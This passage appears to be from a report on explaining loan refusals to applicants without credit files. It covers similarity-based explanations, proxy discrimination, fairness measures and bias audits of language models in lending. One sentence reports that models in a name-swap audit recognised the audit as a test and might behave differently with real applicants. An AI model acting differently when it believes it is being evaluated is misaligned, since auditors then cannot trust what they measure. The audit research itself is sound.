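No applicant read an explanation in any of these tests. Arunkumar V calculated whether a change would reverse a decision, and Geng and colleagues compared one list with another. Such tests can prove that a reason is false or that acting on it would achieve nothing. They can't show whether the invented applicant would understand a letter about her overdrafts, believe it, or have $200 to spare. Only studies of real people can show whether such a letter leaves applicants better off.

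## Explaining a decision by comparison with similar past borrowers

A lender can also explain a refusal by pointing to similar past borrowers instead of listing the applicant's overdrafts and low balance. This is analogous-profile matching, which researchers usually call case-based or example-based explanation. Most people find such comparisons natural, and understanding them requires no knowledge of statistics. But the method requires past borrowers who resemble the applicant, and lenders have few of those for someone with no credit history.

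### Predicting from similar cases or explaining with them

A lender can predict an applicant's risk of default directly from the records of similar past borrowers. If 3 of the 10 most similar borrowers defaulted, the predicted risk is 30%, and a list of those ten people is a complete explanation of the prediction. More often, the lender uses a different model to make the prediction and then a separate program to find similar borrowers who illustrate it.

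The second use is easy to mistake for the first. FinRegLab describes underwriting models in general as comparing applicants with earlier borrowers who had similar characteristics, but a logistic regression does so only indirectly. Training reduces the records of thousands of borrowers to a few weights, and the model then scores applicants without using those records again. An applicant shown three of those borrowers may learn something about people like her, but very little about how the model calculated her score.

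Both uses come from case-based reasoning, an older approach in AI. *Position* (Dodge, 2022) cites its four standard steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution to fit the new problem, and retain the result. Case-based explanations stop after the second step. A loan officer who remembered a similar customer would normally also take the third step and adjust for differences, such as the earlier customer having borrowed half as much.

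### Nearest neighbours

The simplest way to find similar borrowers is to calculate the distance between the applicant x and every past borrower xᵢ, for example as

d(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ |xⱼ − xᵢⱼ| / sⱼ,

and take the k closest. The sum runs over the characteristics j, and sⱼ is the amount by which characteristic j typically varies, the same scaling as in the search for counterfactuals.

The lender also has to choose k, the number of neighbours to compare the applicant with. If 3 out of 10 neighbours defaulted, the 95% confidence interval for the true default rate among such people runs from about 7% to 65%. A thousand neighbours would give a much narrower interval, but many of them wouldn't be very similar to the applicant.

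### ProtoDash

The nearest neighbours may all be near-copies of each other, in which case the fifth adds nothing to the first. ProtoDash is a method that looks for a varied set instead. It is part of a free IBM toolkit that Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe. For a single applicant x, it chooses up to m past borrowers and gives each a weight wᵢ of zero or more, so as to minimise

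k(x, x) − 2 Σᵢ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The function k is a kernel, which measures similarity. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical people and close to 0 for very different ones. The whole expression measures how far the applicant is from a weighted blend of the chosen borrowers. The middle term reduces this distance when the borrowers resemble the applicant, and the last term increases it when they resemble each other. The software adds one borrower at a time, choosing the one expected to bring the biggest improvement, and recalculates all the weights after each addition.

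Suppose borrowers A, B and C have similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 to the applicant. A and B are nearly alike, with a similarity of 0.9, while the similarity between A and C is only 0.1. ProtoDash starts with A, at a weight of 0.8. B is the second most similar to the applicant, but 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.02, so adding B would not help. The same calculation for C gives 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22, so ProtoDash adds C and adjusts the weights to 0.78 for A and 0.22 for C.

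So the people on a ProtoDash list aren't necessarily the ones most similar to the applicant. The list includes C but not B, although B is much more like the applicant. A low weight means that the person adds a little similarity that the main match lacks.

### Robert and his three defaulters

Arya and colleagues illustrate ProtoDash with an online demonstration based on the FICO home-equity data. It is meant for a loan officer. They recommend a different method, close to a counterfactual explanation, for the applicant. In the demonstration, the officer is considering a customer called Robert, and the software shows three earlier customers, all of whom defaulted. The table gives some of the 23 characteristics in the demonstration.

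| | Robert | James | Danielle | Franklin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Robert | – | 0.690 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| External risk estimate (higher is safer) | 78 | 71 | 72 | 69 |
| Average age of accounts, months | 54 | 43 | 74 | 167 |
| Accounts never paid late | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Share of card limits in use | 21% | 17% | 16% | 85% |
| Share of instalment loans still owed | 11% | 89% | 0% | 0% |
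| Months since last credit inquiry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The officer notices that all four people had a credit inquiry within the past month, and decides to refuse Robert for the time being.

That decision has little support. Danielle had been seriously late on an account and Franklin was using 85% of his card limits. Both are familiar reasons for default, and neither applies to Robert. The three matches have an effective sample size of about 1.7 people under a standard formula for weighted samples, (Σw)²/Σw², so most of the evidence comes from James. He matches Robert exactly on 10 of the 23 characteristics, but he still owed 89% of his instalment loans, compared with 11% for Robert. Robert also has a better external risk estimate than any of the three.

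The fact that all three matches defaulted also means little. The demonstration describes them as people with "similar repayment records to the model's prediction". If the software searched only among borrowers whose outcome agreed with the prediction, every match for a high-risk applicant would be a defaulter, however many similar people had repaid. Defaulters are also easy to find in these data because, according to Chen and colleagues, about half the people defaulted.

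The similarity figures are also easy to misread. They are almost certainly ProtoDash weights, which users commonly rescale to add up to 1. These three add up to 0.912, perhaps because the demonstration showed only the top three from a longer list. If so, 0.690 is James's share of the total, not a sign that he is 69% similar to Robert. The rescaled weights would add up to 1 even for an applicant who resembled none of the past borrowers.

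When two of three matches are weak, a reader should set them aside and ask how many borrowers similar to the third repaid. The demonstration doesn't give that number, so the officer has learned almost nothing about Robert's risk beyond the model's prediction.

### The Duke method: a rule first, then a ranking

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes Duke University's entry to the FICO challenge, which chose matches differently. It first finds a short rule that fits the applicant and for which everyone in the data who meets its conditions gets the same prediction. For one applicant, the rule was an external risk estimate below 63 and more than 73% of card limits in use. The model predicted high risk for all 700 people in the data who met both conditions.

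To find the shortest rule, the software solves

minimise Σₚ bₚ, subject to Σₚ bₚ aᵢₚ ≥ 1 for every past case i with the opposite prediction.

Here bₚ is 1 if the rule includes condition p, which must be true of the applicant, and aᵢₚ is 1 if case i fails that condition. Each person with the opposite prediction must fail at least one of the rule's conditions. The shortest rules had 2.9 conditions on average. Some covered very few people, so the software looks for a rule that covers more than ten, allowing one or two extra conditions if necessary.

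The software then collects everyone who satisfies the rule, ranks them by how many characteristics they share with the applicant, and displays the top five. Two people share a characteristic if the model puts their values for it in the same band. For example, external risk estimates of 71 and 75 count as the same, but 75 and 76 count as different. The cutoffs are crude, but because the bands come from the model, "similar" roughly means similar in ways that affect the score. Robert's estimate of 78 puts him in a different risk band from all three of his matches.

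In the published example, the model predicted default for the current applicant and for all five matches.

| Case | Outcome | External risk estimate | Average age of accounts, months | Months since last late payment | Months since oldest account opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | – | 61 | 29 | 7 | 49 |
| 1049 | Defaulted | 61 | 29 | 7 | 49 |
| 1479 | Repaid | 61 | 36 | 11 | 150 |
| 1489 | Defaulted | 59 | 28 | 9 | 58 |
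| 1134 | Defaulted | 56 | 26 | 10 | 30 |
| 1171 | Defaulted | 63 | 38 | 15 | 110 |

Case 1479 repaid, although the model had predicted default. The table therefore gives an applicant a sign of how often the model is wrong about people like her, which most refusal letters leave out. One mistake in five is roughly what she should expect, since the later version of the model was wrong for 26% of the people in its tests. But five cases are too few for an estimate, because one mistake in five is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. Case 1049 may not be a separate person, since it matches the current applicant in every column shown.

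IBM's loan officer refused Robert because he had had a credit inquiry within the past month. All six people in the table had too, including the one who repaid.

The Duke method can match past borrowers on predictions and still reveal mistakes because it doesn't filter on outcomes. A lender that adopts matching should also avoid filtering on outcomes, and should report how many of all the matching borrowers repaid. An applicant would learn far more from "Of the 700 people who met these conditions, X repaid" than from any five individual records.

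### Matching someone who has no file

The IBM and Duke demonstrations both match people on credit bureau data, the source of all 23 characteristics in the FICO records. A credit-invisible applicant would have the code for "no bureau record" in every field. Her distance from every other applicant without a file would be zero, so the engineer from Bangalore would perfectly match an eighteen-year-old who has never had a job. The Duke method might well return a rule with the single condition "no bureau record", which restates the traditional reason code.

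The lender therefore has to match on alternative data and decide how much weight to give each kind of difference. Suppose the lender in the earlier invented example had previously approved two other applicants without files, P and Q. Suppose also that the number of overdrafts typically varies by 1, and that balances typically vary by $600 among all customers but only by $100 among those without a file.

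| | Applicant | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdrafts | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Average balance | $150 | $450 | $200 |
| Model's total (refusal above 0.9) | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Outcome | – | Repaid | Defaulted |
| Distance, using the variation among all customers | – | **0.50** | 2.08 |
| Distance, using the variation among no-file customers | – | 3.00 | **2.50** |
| Distance, using the model's weights | – | 0.90 | **0.65** |

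With the same data on all three people, her closest match is the borrower who repaid if the lender scales by all its customers, but the one who defaulted if it scales by customers without a file. Using the model's own weights is the easiest choice to defend, because a difference then counts as much in the comparison as it does in the score, but any mistake in the weights also carries over.

The problem gets worse as the lender adds data. If the lender records twenty characteristics and only three predict repayment, a match that weights all twenty equally will depend mostly on the other seventeen. Phone model, time of day and browser could then determine which past borrowers count as "similar" to an applicant, even if the scoring model gives these details almost no weight.

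Dodge raises a related objection about characteristics that are missing altogether. When all the relevant facts are available, three people may rank A, B, C by similarity to the applicant. Leaving out one fact may change the order to B, A, C, and leaving out another may change it to C, A, B. Missing data weakens every explanation method, but it weakens those that depend on distance more. A newcomer's entire repayment record is missing, including anything she repaid abroad.

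The two methods respond differently when no past borrower closely resembles the applicant. The Duke software treats the applicant as an outlier and gives an error message if it can't find a rule that covers enough people. ProtoDash can always produce a list, and rescaling the weights makes the list look normal. The error message is much better for newcomers, because the officer can see from it that the lender has no experience of people like them and that the model's score may also be a guess.

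### Only approved applicants have outcomes

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. In the FICO data, the outcome covers the 24 months after the account was opened, so an applicant who never got an account has no outcome. A lender that has refused most newcomers will therefore have few repayment records for them.

The few applicants it approved also differ from those it refused. Under the invented lender's cut-off, an applicant with no file and three overdrafts is approved only with an average balance of at least $350. If the lender has always applied that cut-off, it has never lent to anyone with her three overdrafts and $150 average balance. Every match with a known outcome will therefore be someone the model rated as safer than her.

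If the matched borrowers looked safer than the applicant, their defaults are stronger evidence against her than defaults by her exact equals would be, and their repayments, like P's, are weaker evidence in her favor. The direction of the bias is harder to judge if loan officers made exceptions. An officer who approved a newcomer with a poor score may have relied on an employer's letter or a relative's guarantee, neither of which appears in the data. Matches with those borrowers would make other newcomers look safer than they are.

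The shortage also takes time to fix, because a lender that starts accepting newcomers today must wait two years before any of them has a full outcome by the FICO definition. The lender could collect the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of applicants who just miss the cut-off and recording what happens. This would cause some extra defaults, but it would improve both the scoring model and the explanations.

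### Compatriots, neighbours and privacy

Alternative data can also group people by origin. If the characteristics include a phone's language, transfers to relatives abroad and a postcode, the past borrowers most similar to a Filipino nurse are likely to be other Filipinos, many from the same part of town. She would then learn that the lender had compared her with other Filipinos and that two of them had defaulted. The demonstrations can't show how often this would happen, because the FICO data include neither nationality nor address.

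Here the method could help an auditor even though it offends the applicant. A list of matches who all come from one country is easy to notice, whereas a weighted sum can use a proxy for nationality without anyone noticing. An auditor could run the search on a few hundred refusals and count how many matches come from the same country as the applicant.

Showing real borrowers' details to strangers puts the borrowers' privacy at risk. Replacing their names is not enough, as Dodge notes, because a combination of ordinary details can identify someone indirectly. Robert's table lists 23 exact values for each person, and few people will share all of them. The risk is greater for newcomers, since a town may have only three borrowers of a given occupation and origin, and they may know each other. The lender could print ranges instead of exact values, or report only totals, such as "14 of 20 similar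 borrowers repaid". Totals protect privacy better and are more informative, but the lender needs enough similar borrowers to count.

### Dodge's case against the method

Dodge gives four arguments that designers should generally avoid case-based explanation unless the model itself works by nearest neighbours. He wrote the paper partly because a policy briefing by the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, had listed the method among its suggestions.

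People seem to dislike explanations that compare their case with similar past cases, and participants in several experiments judged them less fair than the alternatives. The method is widely proposed, but the evidence on it is thin. Dodge cites a review of 1,102 papers on explanation by example that found fewer than five with adequate user tests.

Besides the missing characteristics, he points out that the same distance between two applicants can matter more or less, depending on how close they are to the cut-off. Far from the cut-off, a small difference never changes the decision, but near the cut-off it may.

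Third, a few examples can't prove that a decision was right, and sometimes they suggest that it was wrong. An earlier study led by Dodge used a model to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and explained its predictions by counting people with identical features. A typical explanation was that 6 of 10 such people had reoffended. In 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted outcome, so the explanation contradicted the prediction.

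Finally, the method is restrictive, because the lender must still have its training data and be free to show them to others.

The second half of the last argument is serious for the reasons above. The first half matters less in lending because the data are ordinary tables that lenders keep anyway.

The self-contradicting explanations are more useful than Dodge suggests. If most people with an applicant's exact profile repaid and the model predicts default, the loan officer should want to know. Case 1479 is a small example. A feature attribution cannot raise this doubt, because it describes the model's calculation and contains no outcomes. Some of the contradictions will be noise, since 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. That is a reason to print the number of matches beside the percentage rather than hide the result.

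Dodge is right, however, that matches don't explain how another model reached its score. A lender that presents James as the reason for refusing Robert is misleading its own officer, because the model did not compare Robert with James. The lender should label the matches as evidence about the prediction and give the reasons for the score separately. It could also use a nearest-neighbour model, which would make the matches the true reason. It is unclear how much accuracy the lender would lose by doing this. Chen and colleagues compared 29 versions of different models on the FICO data but did not include nearest neighbours.

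Matching is most defensible as a check for consistency. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a financial institution whose data scientists tried the toolkit on several of their own use cases. One of their questions, for which they used ProtoDash, was whether similar inputs get the same decision. This check doesn't require repayment outcomes, so a lender can include the applicants it refused. If two newcomers with nearly the same bank records got different decisions, someone should find out why.

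### Adjusting for the differences

The most constructive answer to Dodge's point about distance is to revise each match to fit the applicant, the step that case-based explanations leave out. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from estate agents and valuers, who price a house by finding similar houses that have sold and adjusting each price for the differences.

Their software uses the AI model to calculate the size of each correction. It changes the comparable house into the house in question in small steps, ideally one characteristic at a time, and records how the model's prediction changes at each step. In one example, a house had sold for $600,000. Reducing its living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet subtracted $76,800, improving its condition by one grade added $2,800, and moving it slightly closer to the centre added $44,800. The adjusted price was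 about $570,700. A second comparable house had an adjusted price of $662,300, and the weighted average of the two was $620,200.

The model's own prediction for the house was only $504,600. It had also undervalued both comparable houses, by 8% and 11%, which a user could see on the same screen. Adjusted comparisons can therefore show how the model treats each difference, as Dodge asks, and still expose its errors.

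The software chooses the steps by minimising a weighted sum of five penalties. The main one is for departing from the model's predictions. The others are for changing many characteristics at once, changing the same characteristic repeatedly, reversing direction, and taking steps of very uneven size.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method by computer on data including house prices, salaries and energy use. They compared it with unadjusted examples, a straight line fitted through the examples, and simpler linear adjustments. The stepwise adjustments came closest to both the true values and the model's predictions. All four methods did worse when the examples were less similar to the case in question, so adjustment only partly solves the newcomer's problem.

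They then recruited 330 people online to estimate house prices or salaries. Each person saw one of the four kinds of explanation, with between one and four examples per case, and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. People with the stepwise adjustments made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other three groups, which did about equally well. Errors were smaller with two examples than with one, but larger with four than with three. If this holds for loans, three matches is a sensible number to show, and the Duke table's five may be too many.

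The experiment has two relevant limits. Every participant saw examples of some kind, so it shows that adjusted examples are better than unadjusted ones, but not that they are better than a list of reasons or no explanation. Also, no participant made a decision about a loan. Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals, who liked the method but had reservations. One pointed out that the in-between houses have never been sold and so have no real price. Another said that a very large adjustment is a sign that the houses are too different to compare.

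A house's sale price can be raised by $2,800, but a past borrower either repaid or didn't, so the lender can adjust only the predicted risk. For the invented applicant, the lender could say that P had the same number of overdrafts but $300 more in the bank, which makes her odds of default about 2.5 times his, according to the model. She has two more overdrafts than Q and $50 less in the bank, which makes her odds nearly double Q's.

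These comparisons are feature attributions with a real person as the reference. The applicant's only problem is her balance when she is compared with P, but it is mainly her overdrafts when she is compared with Q, so the lender's choice of match determines the reason given, just as its choice of comparison group did before. Her lack of a credit file contributes nothing to either comparison, because P and Q had no file either. The matches add two facts from outside the model, that P repaid and that Q defaulted. The lender could add hundreds of such facts for an applicant with a long credit history, but it may have only these two for her.

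## How neutral data can stand in for nationality, race or sex

A lender that never asks where applicants were born can still treat immigrants differently, because other facts about them indicate their birthplace. Detecting this in a scoring formula takes some arithmetic, as well as data that many lenders don't have.

### What makes a feature a proxy

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines a proxy as an input that correlates with a protected group and causally influences the system's output. A postcode that the lender stores but never uses to score applicants is therefore not a proxy by this definition, even in a highly segregated city.

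This definition is too broad, since almost everything about a person correlates at least slightly with their race, sex or origin. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant. The result correlates with race and determines the diagnosis, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race, because it is direct evidence about the disease.

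An intended proxy is a feature that a lender chooses because it identifies people of a particular nationality, race or sex. For example, a lender that wants fewer Arab customers might refuse anyone whose phone is set to Arabic, whether or not the language setting predicts repayment. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), the term "proxy discrimination" originally referred in the United States to deliberate conduct like this.

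An unintended proxy enters the model because it improves accuracy. Suppose immigrants in the data defaulted more often. A feature that is correlated with being an immigrant will then help predict default, even if it has no other connection to repayment, and the model can use it although nobody wants to exclude immigrants.

Other features correlate with group membership but also predict repayment within the group. A lender can tell these from unintended proxies by comparing default rates within each group. Suppose a lender has 800 native-born borrowers, of whom 5% defaulted, and 200 immigrants, of whom 15% did. The table gives the default rates for two features.

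| Default rate | Native-born | Immigrants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly foreign phone contacts | 5% | 15% | 13% |
| Mostly domestic contacts | 5% | 15% | 5.5% |
| Three or more overdrafts | 14% | 29% | 20% |
| Fewer overdrafts | 4% | 9% | 5% |

Borrowers with mostly foreign contacts defaulted more than twice as often as the rest. But contacts made no difference among immigrants or among non-immigrants when each group was considered separately. Foreign contacts predict default only because 160 of the 200 people who mostly have them are immigrants, who defaulted more often. A model without access to immigration status will still penalise foreign contacts, because doing so makes it more accurate.

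Overdrafts predict default in both groups, so they are not a proxy in this sense, but they can still cause a disparate impact. If 30% of the immigrants and 10% of the native-born borrowers have three or more overdrafts, a rule that rejects anyone with that many excludes immigrants at three times the rate of native-born borrowers.

### Why deleting the trait does not help

For a long time, the standard safeguard was to remove the protected trait from the data. Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) call this approach largely obsolete in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor. The reason, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), is that the remaining inputs redundantly encode the same trait.

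Several weak clues can be strong evidence when combined. Suppose 10% of applicants are immigrants, and that a phone set to a foreign language, transfers abroad and a short address history are each four times as common among immigrants as among other applicants. An applicant with one of these clues has a 31% chance of being an immigrant. If the clues are otherwise unrelated, an applicant with all three has an 88% chance.

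The omitted-variable formula, a standard result in statistics, gives the size of the effect on a model's weights. Suppose risk depends on a feature x and on group membership g, which is 1 for immigrants and 0 for everyone else:

risk = βx + γg + other factors.

If the lender fits the model without g, the weight it finds for x is

estimated weight = β + γδ.

Here β is the feature's true weight and γ is the effect of belonging to the group. The slope δ is the increase in the chance of being an immigrant when x rises by one.

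Let x be the share of an applicant's phone contacts who live abroad, from 0 to 1. Suppose the true weight on x is 0.2, the effect of being an immigrant is 0.5, and someone whose contacts are all abroad is 60 percentage points more likely to be an immigrant than someone with none. If immigrant status is deleted from the model, the estimated weight on x becomes 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Of that weight, 0.3, or 60%, comes from the effect of being an immigrant.

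This produces errors in both directions. A native-born export manager whose contacts are all abroad has 0.5 added to her risk score instead of 0.2, because her contacts resemble an immigrant's. An immigrant with no foreign contacts gets the same score as a native-born applicant with none, although the full model would score him 0.5 higher.

Belonging to a group can also lower risk. *Immigration and Credit in America* (Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins, 2025) found that, at age thirty, immigrants had an average US credit score 27 points higher than non-immigrants in the same ZIP code. If being an immigrant lowered risk by 0.2 at the invented lender, deleting immigrant status from the model would make the estimated weight on foreign contacts 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.08. An immigrant whose contacts are all abroad would then look riskier than an equally safe native-born applicant with none, because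 the model would not fully account for immigrants' lower risk.

The formula is exact for linear regression but only a guide for logistic regression. Neural networks and tree models have no single weight for each input that could be split, but combinations of inputs can act as proxies in them in ways that a weighted sum cannot capture.

The formula also suggests a test, in which an auditor fits the model with and without the protected trait and checks whether the feature's weight falls when the trait is added, as it does here from 0.5 to 0.2. Tschantz warns that the test can mislead when inputs overlap. Suppose two inputs are exact copies. Ridge regression, a method that spreads weight across related inputs, gives each a weight of 0.5 when both are present, but gives either one a weight of 1 when the other is left out. The auditor would conclude that each is a proxy for the other, and would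 need outside knowledge to tell which one affects repayment.

Neutral data can gain extra weight in a model by standing in for a trait such as immigrant status. A lender can remove that extra weight by including the trait when fitting the model, then scoring every applicant as if they belonged to the same group. Foreign contacts would then have a weight of 0.2. But the lender needs to know which past borrowers were immigrants.

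### The features that matter for newcomers

Length of residence in the country is the hardest feature to test, because for most native-born adults it equals their age. The lender can't use their data to find out whether a short stay predicts default, so it can only compare recent immigrants with earlier ones. Time at the current address is easier to defend, since native-born people move house too.

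Foreign phone contacts might help predict repayment if they indicate relatives who depend on the applicant's wages. But a lender with bank data can see transfers abroad directly, so it has little reason to count contacts.

How much a phone's language setting reveals about its owner's origin depends on the country. Portuguese is a weak clue in Lisbon but a fairly strong one in Oslo. Tschantz makes a similar point about the language people speak at home, which is much more closely tied to being an immigrant once the country is known. A lender that operates in several countries and tests its inputs one at a time could therefore miss a proxy that appears only when the model combines language with country.

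Chhun and colleagues list device type, postcode and spending habits among the inputs that can correlate strongly with ethnic origin. A cheap phone may also reflect a low income, which affects repayment in every group. If device type still has a large weight after the lender has included income, the lender should find out why.

Neighbourhood affects the value of the house that secures a mortgage, but it is hard to name a similar link for a $300 unsecured loan. The European Commission made a similar distinction for car insurance after the EU's top court ruled in 2011 that insurers could not set prices by sex. Chhun and colleagues report that insurers may still charge more for cars with bigger engines, even though men tend to drive them, because engine size is directly related to risk. Insurers may not set prices by the driver's height, which differs between men and women but has no objective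 link to risk.

### Three measures of fairness, and why they conflict

An auditor can measure a model's effect on each group without knowing which inputs are proxies. The adverse impact ratio divides one group's approval rate by the other's, so it is 1 when the rates are equal. Equal opportunity holds when applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group. Calibration holds when applicants with the same predicted risk default at the same rate in each group. If the model's only output is approve or refuse, the closest equivalent to calibration is an equal repayment rate among approved borrowers in each group.

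Chhun and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an example of two groups of 100 applicants, in which 80 people from group A and 50 from group B would repay. The table shows the results of three policies a bank could choose.

| | Equal approval rates | Equal error rates | Equal reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, A and B | 60 and 60 | 74 and 50 | 80 and 40 |
| Adverse impact ratio | **1.00** | 0.68 | 0.50 |
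| Good borrowers approved, A and B | 75% and 100% | **90% and 90%** | 95% and 76% |
| Approved borrowers who repay, A and B | 100% and 83% | 97% and 90% | **95% and 95%** |

To approve 60 people from group B, the bank has to include 10 who will default, while it turns away 20 good borrowers from group A. If the bank instead makes approvals equally reliable, good borrowers in group B do worse, because it refuses 12 of the 50 in group B and 4 of the 80 in group A.

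The conflict follows from counting the same people in two ways. The good borrowers whom the bank approves are a share of everyone it approves and also a share of all good borrowers, so in each group

approval rate × share of approved who repay = share of applicants who would repay × share of good borrowers approved.

Dividing group B's equation by group A's gives 50/80 = 0.625 for the first factor on the right. If approved borrowers repay at the same rate in both groups, and good borrowers are equally likely to be approved, the adverse impact ratio must also be 0.625. A bank can equalise any two of the approval rate, the repayment rate among approved borrowers and the approval rate among good borrowers, but not all three. Stricter versions of these measures, which also count errors among people who default or whom the bank refuses, conflict even in pairs, except in trivial cases such as a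 model that makes no errors.

The choice of fairness measure depends partly on why groups default at different rates. If one group defaults more because lenders have always charged it higher interest, requiring equal reliability builds the effects of that treatment into the new model. For newcomers, equal opportunity seems the most relevant measure, since it protects applicants who would repay. It is also the hardest to check, because lenders can't observe whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

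Regulators have often preferred the adverse impact ratio because it can be calculated from decisions alone. Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted for hiring, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. Chhun and colleagues find no scientific basis for that threshold. A lender that approves 96% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.83, although it refuses the second group five times as often. Testing many small groups can instead produce false alarms. An auditor who tests a perfectly fair model on 20 subgroups has a 64% chance of finding at least one gap that looks statistically significant.

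### An audit of a southern European lender

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) applied these measures to 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. Alcarva trained several models without any sensitive attributes and compared a marginalised subgroup, defined by ethnicity and social position together, with other applicants.

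Logistic regression, the simplest model, had an AUC of 0.734 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.67. Its approval rate for good borrowers was 16.5 percentage points lower in the marginalised subgroup. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792, but its adverse impact ratio was lower, at 0.58.

Alcarva then tried several corrections. Reweighing changes how much each past borrower counts in training, so that group and repayment are no longer related. In the French example, each good borrower from group B would count as 1.3 people and each defaulter as 0.7. In group A, good borrowers would count as 0.81 and defaulters as 1.75. Both groups would then have a 65% repayment rate in the weighted data. At the southern European lender, reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 1.1 points, so about one more pair in a hundred was ranked in the wrong order.

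Another correction, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to guess an applicant's group from the first model's output and penalises the first model when the guesses are accurate. This gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, both better than the uncorrected logistic regression's.

These results are good evidence that deleting sensitive attributes doesn't produce equal outcomes, and that a lender can reduce the gap without losing much accuracy in ranking applicants. They are weaker evidence of proxy discrimination. The French example shows that different default rates between groups can produce both a ratio of 0.50 and a large gap in approvals of good borrowers, even if every input predicts repayment in its own right. An auditor would have to test the inputs within each group to find out whether the models relied on proxies.

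The 1.1-point drop in AUC may also understate how much the correction worsened the model's predictions. AUC measures only how well a model ranks applicants, so it can stay almost the same even if predicted default rates become too low for one group and too high for another. A lender would want to know how many extra defaults the correction caused.

### Language models given identical finances

Auditors can test a language model more directly by changing only one detail of an application. Cook and Kazinnik (2025) did this in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, using 197 simulated mortgage applications and five open models from 2024. Each application gave the applicant's age, income, credit score, loan amount and two debt ratios. The models set an interest rate once for a white applicant and once for a Black applicant with the same finances.

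In a second version, Cook and Kazinnik replaced the stated race with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where fewer than 1% of students are Black. The table shows the average extra interest for the Black applicant, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and the share of applications where the two rates differed.

| Model | Race stated | Rates differed | University only | Rates differed |
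|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 5 | 22% | 4 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 32 | 17% | 16 | 14% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 23% | 1 | 11% |
| Command R | 23 | 35% | 12 | 51% |
| Command R+ | 16 | 42% | 12 | 26% |

For comparison, Cook and Kazinnik cite an earlier study of real mortgages that found a gap of 6.5 basis points after controlling for similar financial facts. Four of the five models showed a larger gap when the application stated the applicant's race, and three did when it gave only the university. On the average loan of $285,000, 16 basis points cost about $456 a year.

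However, the gap reversed when the application contained only race and a credit score: the rates Command R generated were 97 basis points lower for Black applicants. The university is also an imperfect cue for race, because nearly all Brigham Young students are Mormon and the two universities differ in many other ways. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test with 14.8 million prompts in which the size and direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue.

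A larger and more recent study found no bias of this kind. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. The method could detect bias, since it found the biases they had planted. But the models nearly always recognised an undisguised audit as a test, so they might behave differently with real applications. The order of the applicants also mattered as much as any group difference, which suggests that lenders should not use these models to rank people side by side.

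The more worrying result for newcomers concerns an earlier stage, when software reads the applicant's bank statements. *MortarBench* (2026) tests language-model agents on mortgage paperwork, including identifying deposits that might have come from abroad. The researchers added deposits to a statement and varied only the sender's name. On average, models flagged deposits as possibly foreign 58 percentage points more often when the sender had a non-English name than when the sender had an English one. The researchers' own agent reduced the gap to 33 points.

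The deposits were marked as ACH credits, and ACH is a mainly domestic US payment network, so the names were poor grounds for suspecting that the money was foreign. An immigrant whose cousin across town repays her $500 could have to prove that the money isn't from abroad. An audit that looked only at final approvals would miss the mistake, because it would already be in the data.

### What an explanation can add

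A feature attribution can reveal that a suspicious input affected the score. If an applicant's letter lists her foreign phone contacts as a factor, she can challenge their use. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, make this argument for explaining single decisions.

But she can't tell from the attribution whether the input is a proxy. At the invented lender, foreign contacts have a weight of 0.5, so an applicant whose contacts are all abroad gets a contribution of 0.5 compared with someone who has none. The Shapley calculation gives that figure whether the true weight is 0.5 or 0.2, because it describes only what the model does with the input. Any split of the 0.5 into a true weight of 0.2 and a proxy effect of 0.3 depends on facts about immigrants that weren't in its data.

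*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025) proves that, for explanations based on formal logic, no input counts as a proxy for a protected trait if the background knowledge used in the explanation does not mention that trait.

A counterfactual has the same limitation. If switching the phone from Arabic to English leads to an approval, the language setting affected the decision, but the test doesn't show why the setting predicts default. A proxy spread over ten inputs can be missing from the list of reasons, as the missing file was when the lender split it into six indicators. Lenders can also produce explanations that hide a proxy the model still uses.

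An auditor therefore needs to know which group each borrower belongs to and whether they repaid. She can then check whether foreign contacts predict default among immigrants and, separately, among native-born borrowers. She can also compare the default rates of immigrants and other borrowers who received the same score. If immigrants with a predicted default rate of 6% default only 3% of the time, while the prediction is right for everyone else, the model has overstated the immigrants' risk.

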